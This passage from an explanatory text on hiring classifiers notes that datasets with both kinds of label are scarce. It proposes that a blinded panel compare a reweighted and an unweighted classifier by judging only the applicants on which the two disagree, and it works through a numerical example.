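Datasets with both kinds of label "remain very scarce", according to Legast and colleagues. Even a good one shows only how a method performs on past cases, and none of the tests in this section tracked a reweighted classifier in actual use. The health-cost algorithm described earlier is a real product, but its correction used a new label rather than reweighting.

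An employer could gather better evidence without relabeling the whole archive. An independent panel can compare the accuracy of a reweighted classifier and an unweighted one by judging only the applicants on whom the two classifiers disagree, since both are right or both are wrong about everyone else. If the classifiers disagree about 60 of 1,000 applicants and the panel sides with the reweighted one in 40 cases, the reweighted classifier is right about 20 more applicants, so its accuracy is two percentage points higher. The panel must not know which classifier accepted which applicants.
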